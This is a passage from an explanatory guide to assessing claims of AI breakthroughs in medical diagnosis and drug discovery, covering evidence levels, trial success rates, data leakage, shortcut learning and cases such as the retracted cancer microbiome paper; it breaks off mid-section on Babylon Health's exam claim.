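# How to judge claims of AI breakthroughs in medical diagnosis and drug discovery

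## What a breakthrough claim must show: the stages of proof for tests and for drugs

Artificial intelligence (AI) helps to diagnose disease, mostly by reading scans and patient records, and to discover drugs, mostly by designing molecules. Announcements in both fields often use the word breakthrough for results that range from a high score on stored scans to longer survival in a trial. Among small drug companies, programmes that used AI passed phase 1, the first stage of human testing, 75% of the time in the latest three-year window, well above comparable programmes without AI, according to the health-data company IQVIA (Roland, 2026, *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*). In phase 2, where researchers look for the first signs that a drug helps patients, the AI programmes did about as well as the others.

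From here on, a medical breakthrough means a large, reproducible gain in patient outcomes over the best existing practice, or a large, reproducible gain in cost or access at equal outcomes. Patient outcomes are results that matter directly to the patient, such as survival, symptoms or avoiding a complication. The comparison with best existing practice matters because a program that beats a junior doctor has not beaten the specialist who would normally check the scan, and a new drug that beats a placebo may still do less than a cheap pill already on the market. Reproducible means the gain recurs with other patients and in other hospitals. Many useful products do not meet this definition, and a claim can be true and worth acting on without describing a breakthrough.

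Tests and drugs need different proof because a drug acts on the body, while a test affects the patient only when someone acts on its result. The proof for a test therefore has to cover the doctor's judgement and the treatment that follows, as well as the result itself.

### The stages for a diagnostic test

Fryback and Thornbury (1991) set out the usual scheme for grading evidence about tests in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*. They sorted evidence on scans into six levels and argued that success at each level is logically necessary for success at the next but does not guarantee it. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, adapted the levels to AI software and listed typical measures for each. Boverhof, Redekop and colleagues (2024), in *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)*, matched the levels with suitable study designs.

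| Level | Question about an AI tool | Typical measure | Suitable study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | Does the software handle the images reliably? | Reproducibility, error rate | Test on a set of images |
| 2. Accuracy | Does its output match who has the disease? | Share of sick people flagged, share of healthy people cleared | Test on a set of images |
| 3. Effect on diagnosis | Do doctors diagnose better or faster with it? | Doctors' performance with and without AI | Simulated or randomised controlled trial |
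| 4. Effect on treatment | Do patients get different care? | Change in treatment or follow-up tests | Randomised controlled trial |
| 5. Patient outcome | Do patients end up healthier? | Survival, illness, quality of life | Randomised controlled trial or cohort study |
| 6. Value to society | Is the gain worth the money? | Cost per year of healthy life gained | Economic evaluation |

A randomised controlled trial assigns people, clinicians or clinics by chance to get an intervention or not, so that the groups are comparable. A cohort study follows people who got the AI and people who didn't, without assigning them to either group. It is cheaper and can run for longer, but the two groups may have differed from the start.

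Boverhof and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary AI tool for stroke, which can also show how a tool may succeed at one level and fail at the next. The software may process brain scans the same way every time (level 1) and still give wrong results. It may find blocked arteries correctly (level 2) but change few if any diagnoses, because the radiologist on duty would have seen nearly all of them anyway. If the tool does speed up diagnosis (level 3), the hospital may have no team free to perform a thrombectomy, the procedure that removes the clot. Extra thrombectomies (level 4) help only patients who still have brain tissue to save. Even if the tool reduces brain damage (level 5), the same money might do more good elsewhere.

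Better accuracy can also mislead. First10EM's *Evidence for Diagnostic Tests*, a guide for emergency doctors, points out that a more sensitive test may pick up a different spectrum of disease from the one doctors already know how to treat. If the extra cases are mild ones that would never have troubled anybody, the test detects more disease without improving anyone's health.

These stages of proof best fit claims of better health. A claim of equal health at lower cost needs different evidence. An AI system that reads scans exactly as well as a second radiologist changes no diagnosis or treatment, but it may free that radiologist for other work. For such cases, Boverhof and colleagues recommend simply comparing costs, provided there is good reason to think that outcomes stay the same. Showing this usually takes a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that a new method is not worse than the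 old one by more than a set margin.

Few products have published evidence at the higher levels. Antonissen and colleagues searched for papers on 173 radiology AI products that held a CE certificate, which the European Union requires of medical devices, in March 2023. They found no peer-reviewed evidence for 34% of the products. Another 35% had evidence at levels 1 and 2 only, and 31% had something at level 3 or above, up from 18% of 100 products in 2020. The 31% overstates how many products have been shown to benefit patients, because a study in which radiologists read scans with and without AI already counts as level 3. However, manufacturers must supply clinical evidence to get the certificate but need not publish it, so a product without papers may have data that outsiders cannot see. Large trials have also appeared since 2023, most of them in breast screening.

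Even a good result at level 5 may not hold elsewhere. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), the report of an expert meeting convened by the medical journal JAMA, concluded that a tool's effects depend heavily on its interface, its users' training and where they use it. It also found that the health effects of medical AI often go unmeasured, because evaluation is very hard or because nobody requires it. Since results can differ between places, Boverhof and colleagues add a seventh level, local efficacy, which is whether the benefit holds in the particular hospital that is thinking of buying the tool.

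### Accuracy, and how common the disease is

Accuracy is the most common kind of evidence. Accuracy studies made up 57% of the newer papers in the review by Antonissen and colleagues, and accuracy terms appear in almost every claim about diagnostic AI.

To measure a test's accuracy, researchers first need a way to decide who really has the disease. This is called the reference standard, or the gold standard in older texts. A National Academies text on efficacy studies describes researchers using coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, to check whether an electrical tracing of the heart under stress had correctly identified coronary artery disease. Errors in the reference standard distort the accuracy figures. If researchers grade an AI system against the opinion of two radiologists, a high score means that the system agrees with them, and if it finds a tumour that both missed,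 that counts as an error. A biopsy or a few years of follow-up is more reliable.

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. Most AI systems produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which the system flags a patient. Lowering the cut-off catches more sick people but causes more false alarms, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls.

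The AUC, short for "area under the curve", sums up a test's performance across all cut-offs. It normally runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect), and equals the probability that a randomly chosen sick person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A system with an AUC of 0.95 ranks patients well, but a clinic uses one cut-off, and two systems with the same AUC can perform differently there. One may be better at catching the last few cases and the other at avoiding false alarms. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, makes the same point about models that rank chemical compounds, where two with nearly identical overall scores can behave very differently in use.

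A patient who tests positive wants to know how likely they are to have the disease. The positive predictive value, the share of people with positive results who have the disease, measures this. It depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. Suppose 10,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Half have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
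| People with the disease | 5,000 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged (90%) | 4,500 | 90 |
| Of these, missed | 500 | 10 |
| People without the disease | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged (10%) | 500 | 990 |
| Of these, cleared | 4,500 | 8,910 |
| Everyone flagged | 5,000 | 1,080 |
| Positive predictive value | 4,500 ÷ 5,000 = 90% | 90 ÷ 1,080 = about 8% |

The test is the same in both columns. In the second, the healthy outnumber the sick 99 to 1, so a 10% error rate among the healthy produces 11 false alarms for every true case detected. Higher sensitivity would barely help. Even if the test caught all 100 sick people, its positive predictive value would rise only to 100 ÷ 1,090, about 9%. To get back to 90%, the test could produce only 10 false alarms among the 9,900 healthy people, a specificity of 99.9%.

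A study can include equal numbers of sick and healthy cases, while nearly everyone who comes for screening is healthy. A developer can truthfully report 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity from such a study, but far fewer than 90% of positive results would be correct in screening.

A test with a positive predictive value of 8% can still be useful. In the second column, the risk among flagged people has risen from 1% to 8%, and among cleared people it has fallen to 10 in 8,920, or about 0.1%. The test may be well worth using if a cheap and safe second test can sort the 1,080 flagged people, but probably not if the next step is surgery or a lung biopsy. Accuracy figures alone cannot show whether the test is worth using, so the higher levels of the scheme are still needed.

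### The stages for a drug

Drug development starts with a target, usually a protein, that researchers believe drives a disease, based on genetic or biochemical evidence. They then have to confirm that altering the target would help. Next they screen large collections of molecules, in the laboratory or on a computer, for hits, which bind to the target and change what it does. Chemists rework the best hits to improve their binding strength, their selectivity (leaving other proteins alone), their solubility, and how the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes them. *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation*, a 2025 review, describes this sequence. If it succeeds, the resulting molecule is the drug candidate.

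People call a drug AI-discovered when they credit its target or its molecule largely to AI. The label has no regulatory definition and covers quite different achievements. Most of the AI-enabled programmes Roland counted used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target, and fewer used it to find the target.

A hit, meaning a molecule that binds to its target, is still far from being a drug. Shaywitz, who began his industry career at the drug company Merck, notes that public databases hold more than a million molecules known to be biologically active, while only thousands of drugs are on the market. Besides binding, a drug has to reach the right tissue in sufficient amounts, do no serious harm, and work in people. So an AI system that finds thousands of new binders, or finds them in days instead of months, may be a real advance in chemistry but barely change the odds of a new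 medicine.

There is no good recent figure for how many compounds get from the laboratory to a first human trial. *Early Drug Development and Evaluation of Putative Antitubercular Compounds*, a 2021 review, found none and repeated the common statement that, of 5,000 compounds entering preclinical tests, five reach human trials and one reaches the market. The implied one-in-five success rate from human trials to market is higher than the rate in recent trial data.

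Animal tests come next. They check whether a candidate is safe enough to give to people and whether it does anything useful in a living body. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, traced 281 therapies first studied in animals more than ten years earlier. Half had reached some study in people, 40% a randomised controlled trial and 5% approval. The researchers also found 86% agreement between positive results in animals and in people, which seems hard to reconcile with the 5% approval rate. Much of the difference probably arises because agreement can be calculated only for therapies that were tested in people, and because a "positive" human study could be a small pilot or a good result on a secondary measure.

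Effects also shrink as treatments move from animals to people. One of the reviews that Ineichen and colleagues drew on found that, across 37 stroke treatments, the benefit fell from animal studies to early human trials and fell again in phase 3. Researchers had often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, whereas stroke patients tend to be old and to have several illnesses. Tumours treated with a virus designed to attack cancer regressed in 80% to 100% of cases in animals and in 0% to 24% in people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review, found that 20% of 1,257 rodent studies of injury led to human trials. Among 83 drugs that reached those trials, only three were new drugs that regulators approved for the use first tested.

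Human trials run in three phases, and a regulator then reviews the results. The pass rates below come from *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), which analysed 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023 for the data company Citeline. The trial sizes come from *Step 3*, a guide by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Stage | Main question | Typical size | Share that passes |
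|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | 47.3% |
| Phase 2 | Are there first signs of benefit, and what are the side effects? | Up to several hundred patients | 28.0% |
| Phase 3 | Does a large trial confirm the benefit? | 300 to 3,000 patients | 55.0% |
| Regulator's review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | No new trial | 91.8% |

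Multiplying the four rates gives 0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067, so about one programme in 15 that enters phase 1 ends in approval.

That 6.7% is an average over very different diseases. Chancellor's figures run from 19.1% for blood disorders to 4.5% for respiratory disease, with cancer at 4.7%, so an AI-discovered cancer drug should be compared with other cancer drugs. The rate also depends on the method of counting. Citeline counts each pairing of a drug with a disease as a separate programme, so a drug that succeeds in one disease and fails in four counts as one success and four failures. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, counted each drug once, up to its first approval, at 18 large companies from 2006 to 2022. On average 14.3% succeeded, and company rates ranged from 8% to 23%. Both methods are valid,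 but a developer that compares its own record, counted by drug, with an industry rate counted by programme will seem to be doing about twice as well against the industry as it is.

"Passing" a phase means that the company moved to the next one, which is partly a business decision. Phase 1 pass rates fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to under 40% in 2021–23, and Chancellor attributes much of this to companies now enrolling patients early, looking for signs of benefit straight away and stopping weak drugs sooner. A company that continues with a doubtful drug will have a better phase 1 record and probably a worse phase 2 record. A high phase 1 rate is therefore weak evidence unless the later rates hold up.

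Phase 2 is the hardest stage because it is usually the first serious test of the idea behind the drug. Phase 1 mainly examines whether people tolerate the molecule and how the body handles it, while phase 2 examines whether acting on the target affects the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, an October 2026 review, draws this distinction when discussing AI-discovered drugs. A well-made molecule aimed at the wrong target passes phase 1 and fails phase 2. Shaywitz and his co-authors modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success across the whole process and found that better clinical success, especially around phase 2, would help most. Much AI work instead goes into finding hits, where data are plentiful.

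The reasons drugs fail are consistent with this. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) pooled published figures since 1963 and found that roughly 80% to 91% of drugs entering trials failed throughout that period, and that 77% of failures had biological causes such as poor safety or lack of effect. Some of the researchers work for groups that campaign against animal experiments, and the paper uses the result to argue for alternatives, but its overall failure rates are close to the industry's own.

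Clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026). At that pace, a drug that entered its first human trial in 2022 would reach approval around 2032. We would therefore expect no approved AI-discovered drugs in the first few years after a burst of new candidates, whether or not the method works.

### Endpoints and surrogate endpoints

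Every trial of a drug or test has an endpoint, the result it is designed to measure. Most have several, and the primary endpoint is the one researchers choose in advance to judge whether the trial succeeded. Choosing it in advance guards against lucky results. If a useless treatment is judged on 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. When a trial misses its primary endpoint and the press release leads with another result, that other result is a reason to run a further trial.

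The best endpoint is a patient outcome, but patient outcomes can take years to appear. Researchers therefore often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome, such as a blood marker in a drug trial or the number of tumours detected in a screening trial. A surrogate is useful to the extent that it predicts what happens to patients, a property called predictive validity. Some surrogates do not, and measuring them more precisely does not help. Shaywitz writes that high-quality data on a weak proxy let researchers "characterize the wrong thing with greater precision".

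To show that a surrogate works, researchers have to measure both it and the patient outcome repeatedly, in enough trials to see whether a change in one goes with a change in the other. Shaywitz recalls how much of this work it took before colleagues at Merck would stop a drug based on a biological marker. Getting a regulator to accept a marker as a trial endpoint is harder still. Companies also have less incentive to do this work than to develop a molecule they can patent, because a proven surrogate helps their competitors just as much. Shaywitz therefore suggests that disease foundations and public funders may have to pay for much of it.

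## Accuracy on stored cases

The most common way to test a medical AI system is on old cases whose answers are already known. Researchers collect X-rays, patient records or exam questions, train the model on some of them and score it on the rest. A typical split uses 70% of patients for training, 10% for adjusting the model's settings and 20% for the final test. These tests are cheap and fast, can use more than 100,000 images, and put no patient at risk from a wrong answer.

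A model's accuracy on stored cases predicts its performance in a clinic only if the model has never seen those cases in any form and they resemble the patients the clinic will treat. Developers often break one of these conditions without noticing, which usually raises the score.

### Data leakage

Data leakage means that information about the answers reaches a model during training, which inflates its test score. In the simplest case, the same patient appears in both the training and test data. A CT scan, for example, consists of dozens or hundreds of image slices. If researchers split the slices at random, slices from one patient end up in both sets, and the model can get a test slice right by recognising that patient's chest. Leakage is subtler when a model that predicts an infection has access to the antibiotics a doctor prescribed after diagnosing it, or when researchers rescale all the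 data together before splitting them, which leaves traces of the test data in the training data.

In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 20 papers that had found leakage in 17 fields, many of them medical. Reviewers had flagged 48 of 71 papers in clinical epidemiology, 53 of 100 in neuropsychiatry and 21 of 24 in one review of medical models. The total was 329 papers, revised to 294 in the peer-reviewed version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023). By May 2024 the running list on Princeton University's web page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts show that leakage is not a rare beginner's mistake, but they don't show how common it is in medical AI as a whole, because people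 tend to review a field for errors when they already suspect some.

Leakage is also hard to detect by reading a paper. Kapoor and Narayanan re-ran studies that predicted civil wars, a field in which complex models supposedly beat much older statistical methods. The advantage disappeared once they corrected the leakage, and they could not have found any of the errors without the code and data.

### The cancer microbiome paper

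In March 2020, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues reported in *Nature* that most major cancers carry their own mix of microbes (*Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*). The group, led by Rob Knight at the University of California San Diego, searched 18,116 samples from 33 types of cancer for genetic traces of bacteria and viruses. The samples came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of sequenced tumours. Machine-learning models trained on the microbe counts could tell one cancer from the others, most with 95% to 100% accuracy. The group also used microbial traces in blood plasma to separate 69 healthy people from 100 people with prostate cancer, lung cancer or melanoma. The results suggested that one blood test might find many cancers, and the work was key to the founding of a start-up, Micronoma.

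However, some of the microbes the models relied on made no sense, including organisms from the deep sea and other extreme places that nobody had ever reported in humans. The top marker for one cancer of the adrenal gland was *Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus, according to Steven Salzberg of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024).

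Salzberg was the senior scientist on the re-analysis, *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023). The team went back to the original counts, downloaded the raw sequences of 1,255 samples from three cancers, and found two separate errors.

One was contamination of the database. Sequencing machines read genetic material in short fragments (reads), and nearly all the reads from a tumour are human. Poore and colleagues set aside the reads that matched the human genome and compared the rest with about 60,000 microbial genomes. This step missed between 1.4 and 3.3 million human reads per sample on average. Many of the bacterial genomes were unfinished drafts containing stretches of human DNA labelled as bacterial, and the database did not include the human genome itself, so the software counted human reads as bacteria. In bladder cancer,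 the original counts averaged 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per sample, while Gihawi and colleagues found 36.

They checked this explanation on a single bladder tumour. When they compared its leftover reads with *Streptococcus* genomes alone, about 1.4 million matched, but 98% of those turned out to be human. Adding the human genome to the database reduced the matches to fewer than 11,000.

The other error came from a step called normalisation. Sequencing centres produce slightly different data, and Poore and colleagues adjusted the counts to remove those differences. The adjustment also gave samples of the same cancer their own distinctive values. Only one of the 17,625 samples in the final data contained any *Hepandensovirus*. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenal tumours had exactly the same value for it, 3.078874655. Only 77 of all the other samples had a value that low, so a model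 could identify the cancer from that number alone.

If normalisation had created the signal, the models should work even with no microbes in the data. To test this, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumour samples and 66 microbes for which every raw count was zero, so the raw data contained nothing a model could learn from. They then replaced the zeros with the normalised values for the same samples and microbes and ran the original code. Across 32 cancers, the median sensitivity was 94% and the median specificity 90%, and 14 of the 32 models matched or exceeded the originals on AUC. Gihawi and colleagues did not know exactly where the normalisation had gone wrong, but this test makes it very hard to attribute the original scores to microbes.

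In February 2024 the original team, Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They said the cancer type was never an input to the normalisation software. They also re-ran the models separately within each sequencing centre, where there were no differences between centres to remove. Raw and normalised counts did equally well, and the models relied on similar microbes. They found human contamination in only about 1% of the genomes in their databases. They added that the critics had filtered the reads with a more complete human genome that did not exist in 2020. When they cleaned the data again with newer methods, they still found differences between cancers.

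The within-centre test is a reasonable answer to the complaint about normalisation, but does not address the miscounted human reads. Kidney and lung tumours produce different human RNA, so raw counts could separate the two cancers even if most of the reads counted as bacterial were human. And 1% of 60,000 genomes is still about 600, and human reads from every sample can be wrongly matched to each of them. The re-cleaned data were the reply's best evidence because they address both complaints.

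*Nature* sent the dispute to expert reviewers, who confirmed that some of the findings were no longer supported. The editors retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, more than four years and 610 citations after publication, and all its authors agreed to the retraction. Knight has since said that the retraction was warranted but that the paper's major conclusions are true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review.

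Researchers had downloaded the same data for more than a dozen other studies. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew theirs, a model that predicted cancer survival and drug response, after they re-analysed its data with an updated method and could not reproduce the results (*Retraction Note*). *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, a later recount of 5,734 samples, again found that many of the original counts were over 1,000 times too high. The argument about the normalisation step was still going on in May 2025, when Salzberg accused two defenders of the method of refuting a claim he had never made (*Reply to Austin and Korem*). The near-perfect accuracy that made the 2020 paper famous has not held up, though nobody in this dispute doubts that some microbes cause cancer, as *Helicobacter pylori* does in the stomach.

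### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

A model can also score well by learning a real pattern in the data that has nothing to do with the disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They then tested it on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana. This is external validation, which means testing a model on patients from places or times not used to build it.

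| Model trained on | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC at the other training hospital | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai) | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH) | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on a mix of their patients, far higher than the other two models. When scored on each hospital separately, it got 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as the single-hospital models.

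The explanation is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. The AUC is the share of pairs of one sick and one healthy person in which the model gives the sick person the higher score, with ties counting as half. In the mixed data, about 91% of the sick came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the healthy from the NIH, so in roughly 73% of pairs the sick person is a Mount Sinai patient and the healthy one an NIH patient. A model that gave all Mount Sinai patients one score and all NIH patients a lower one, whatever their lungs looked like, would rank all those pairs correctly. It would tie on the 25% of pairs in which both patients come from the same hospital and be wrong on the remaining 2%, so its AUC would be about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule on their test patients and got 0.861.

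A model can follow such a rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. A network trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray alone was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both training hospitals. Its clues included the metal markers that staff place on the film to show left and right. The researchers then built artificial mixtures of 20,000 patients in which they controlled how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was equally common at both, the model did about as well in Indiana as on patients from the training hospitals. When they made it much more common at one hospital, the model's score rose on the mixed patients and fell in Indiana.

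The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, and neither single-hospital model's performance fell there by more than the margin of error. The study is also old, but today's much stronger image models are, if anything, better at recognising a hospital, so the problem comes from the choice of training data and persists as models improve.

### The COVID-19 imaging models

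In 2020 hundreds of research groups built models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and CT scans, or to predict how ill a patient would become. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, reviewed the papers released by 3 October that year. Of the 2,212 papers they found, 415 looked relevant and 61 described their methods well enough to assess in detail (62 in the version published in 2021). They judged none of the 61 models fit for clinical use, although reported accuracy was 88% to 99% for the leading X-ray models and the reported AUC was perfect for some CT models.

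Failing the documentation check did not mean a model was bad. Some excluded papers had appeared in good journals but left out details such as how the researchers chose the final model. The 61 papers that passed had more serious problems.

Many used unsuitable comparison groups. Sixteen of the 61 used a public set of pneumonia X-rays for their patients without COVID-19, apparently unaware that these came from children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could score well by distinguishing children from adults. Roberts and colleagues describe an experiment in which another group removed the lungs from the images. A model could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.9997, and could "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68. A separate study, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, concluded that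 models built in this way got most of their performance from such shortcuts.

Differences in severity can inflate a model's accuracy just as much. Many public COVID-19 images came from journal articles, which tend to show unusual or severe cases. Staff X-ray very ill patients in bed, from the front, and other patients standing, from behind, so a model may learn to detect the angle of the picture. Even a model that uses the lungs has an easy task if it only has to separate severe pneumonia from healthy chests. It may do this perfectly and still be of little help to a doctor whose patients all have a cough and a fever, some from early COVID-19 and others from flu or bacterial pneumonia.

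The reference standard was often weak too. Anyone could upload images to several of the public collections, so nobody could be sure that every "COVID-19" image came from an infected person. In a few studies, researchers labelled the images by looking at them. Others used the laboratory swab test, which is more reliable but misses some infections, so no model could appear better than the swab. Zech and colleagues had a milder form of this problem, because at two of their three hospitals software had extracted the diagnosis from radiologists' written reports. Their model therefore learned what radiologists tend to write.

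Nearly all the papers that reported sensitivity and specificity also left out their cut-off and took the figures from the test data. If researchers try many cut-offs on the test results and report the best one, part of the reported performance is luck. The sound procedure is to fix the cut-off on the development data and apply it unchanged to the test patients. The risk is greatest in small samples. Among externally validated COVID-19 models, the typical test set contained about 40 people with the outcome. If a model identifies 36 of 40, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 97%.

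There was also data leakage. People had combined public image sets and reissued them under new names, sometimes with duplicate images. One paper reported an external validation on a set that contained both of the sets used for training. It was one of only 13 papers, out of 61, that reported any external validation.

Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) also reached much the same verdict, on a wider range of models that included those using blood tests and symptoms. Their review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, appeared in the medical journal *BMJ*, and they kept updating it. It covered 232 models published up to July 2020. They rated the risk of bias as high for 226 (97%) and unclear for the other six. Of the 75 models that relied on medical images, 73% used data collected in an inappropriate or unclear way, such as by selecting sick and healthy people separately.

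In the final version, completed in 2022, Wynants and colleagues dropped the diagnostic models because swab tests had become easy to get. They found 606 models, or validations of models, for predicting who would catch COVID-19 or become seriously ill with it. They rated 545 at high risk of bias and 29 at low risk. Five groups of models performed adequately in sound studies.

### Exam questions and conversations

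Developers test language models, the technology behind chatbots, on stored questions instead of stored scans. The best-known set, MedQA, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google's Med-PaLM answered 67.6% of them correctly in late 2022, its successor reached 86.5% in 2023, and the best models passed 90% in 2024. With scores that high, the test can no longer show which of two good models is better.

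Leakage is difficult to rule out here because language models learn from enormous amounts of web text, which includes exam questions and discussions of their answers. One way to check is to change the question so that a remembered answer no longer helps. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi and colleagues took 68 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", making that the right choice. All six models they tested did worse, with drops from about 9 percentage points for the best reasoning model to about 38 for the weakest performer. Stronger models have since replaced all six, and part of the drop may have a cause other than memorization, since people also tend to find such questions harder. Still, a doctor who had worked out the diagnosis would probably not lose a third of their marks because one option was reworded.

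A similar check for questions that include an image is to remove the image. When Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Readiness*, leading models often still chose the right answer. Some of those questions could probably be answered from the text alone, so they did not test whether a model could read a scan.

Real patients do not come with a list of four possible answers, so newer tests use conversations. In May 2025 the AI company OpenAI published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by 262 doctors. Its o3 model earned 60% of the available points, against 32% for GPT-4o, released a year earlier. On the hardest 1,000 conversations o3 earned 32%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, earned 46%. Progress is much easier to see on this scale than on MedQA, and the questions are closer to what people ask. The reference standard is weaker,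 though, because a high mark means that another language model judged the reply to contain what the doctors thought a good reply should contain. It does not show that anyone followed the advice or that the advice was right.

### What a high score establishes

If the test cases are new to the model and the reference standard is sound, a high score shows that the scan or record contains information about the disease and that the model can extract it. Most useful diagnostic tools start with such a result. Even the pneumonia model that had learned to recognise hospitals ranked patients in Indiana much better than chance would. A low score is also informative, because a model that does poorly on conveniently chosen cases is unlikely to do better on harder ones.

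External validation makes the finding much stronger, and scores from sound external tests are often modest. In the final review by Wynants and colleagues, the studies at low risk of bias reported C index scores, which work like the AUC, of 0.77 to 0.93 for newly developed models and 0.56 to 0.78 for existing models tested on other patients. The two ranges come from partly different models, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much a score falls. Some models still perform well on new patients. One for diagnosing COVID-19, developed on 11,672 people in the United States, scored 0.84 on 2,295 later patients from other centres. Others perform badly, as a sepsis alert did after hundreds of American hospitals had installed it.

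A good external score doesn't prove that the model detects the disease itself. If staff everywhere X-ray their sickest patients in bed, the same shortcut works in every hospital. External validation alone may miss it, according to the study of shortcuts in COVID-19 models.

The most convincing study of stored cases includes every patient who came to a clinic with the relevant symptoms over some period, at a hospital that had no part in building the model. It fixes the cut-off for a positive result beforehand and checks the diagnosis by biopsy or follow-up. Because the share of patients with the disease matches the clinic's, the study can report positive predictive value as well as sensitivity and specificity. It cannot show how many cases the model caught that the doctor would have missed.

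## Comparisons of AI with doctors on test cases

To learn whether an AI system catches what a doctor would miss, researchers have to give both the same cases, usually old scans or vignettes (written descriptions of a patient). Some studies compare the system's answers with the doctors' answers. Others compare doctors who are allowed to use the system with doctors who aren't, which is closer to how a hospital would use it.

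In either design, the doctors' score matters as much as the AI's. Researchers decide which doctors take part, what they may look up, how hard the cases are and how graders mark the answers, and any of these choices can widen or narrow the gap between the two scores.

### Google's mammogram study

McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020), in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on old mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK and 3,097 in the United States. They compared its readings with the decisions radiologists had made at the time. A woman counted as having cancer if a biopsy confirmed it within 39 months in the UK or 27 months in the United States, so the reference standard included cancers that the radiologists had missed.

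In the American data, the system cut false alarms by 5.7 percentage points and missed cancers by 9.4. In the British data, the gains over the first radiologist to read each scan were only 1.2 and 2.7 points. British screening uses two readers for every mammogram, and the claim for that process was more modest. In a simulation, the system took over 88% of the second reader's work and the results were no worse.

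Six American radiologists also read 500 of the American cases for the study. They averaged an AUC of 0.625, compared with 0.740 for the system. Both figures are low, probably because the researchers included many difficult cases and because some cancers that appeared two years later would have been barely visible on the scan. The main comparison favoured the radiologists in one respect, because they had seen each woman's history and earlier mammograms in the clinic, while the system had only the latest images.

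Nobody outside the team could check the result, because Google had released neither its code nor the trained model, and the paper left out settings needed to rebuild the model. Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues objected to this in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* in October 2020. They accepted that hospitals cannot always publish scans, but wanted at least a few independent investigators to have access.

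McKinney and colleagues replied that their code depended on Google's internal tools and hardware. Researchers could apply for the British scans, but Google did not have the right to share the American ones. They added some missing details to the methods but kept the model private, partly because medical software is regulated and it was unclear who would be liable for its mistakes.

The reply is fair about the American scans but weaker on the trained model, which outside researchers could have run on their own patients' scans under an agreement. Haibe-Kains and colleagues did not show that the result was wrong, and they had no way to check. The critics of the cancer microbiome paper found its errors because they could get the data and run the original code.

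### Babylon's exam claim

In June 2018 Babylon Health, a London company with a symptom-checking app, announced that its AI had scored 81% on questions from the exam that British doctors take to become general practitioners. The exam's average pass mark over the previous five years was 72%. However, Babylon compiled the test itself from published sample questions and exam-preparation material, and included only questions on diagnosis.

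Babylon's scientists also compared their AI with seven doctors on 100 vignettes (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors*). The AI scored 80%, and the doctors scored between 64% and 94%.

Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018) examined that study for the *Lancet* in *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*. They made several objections:

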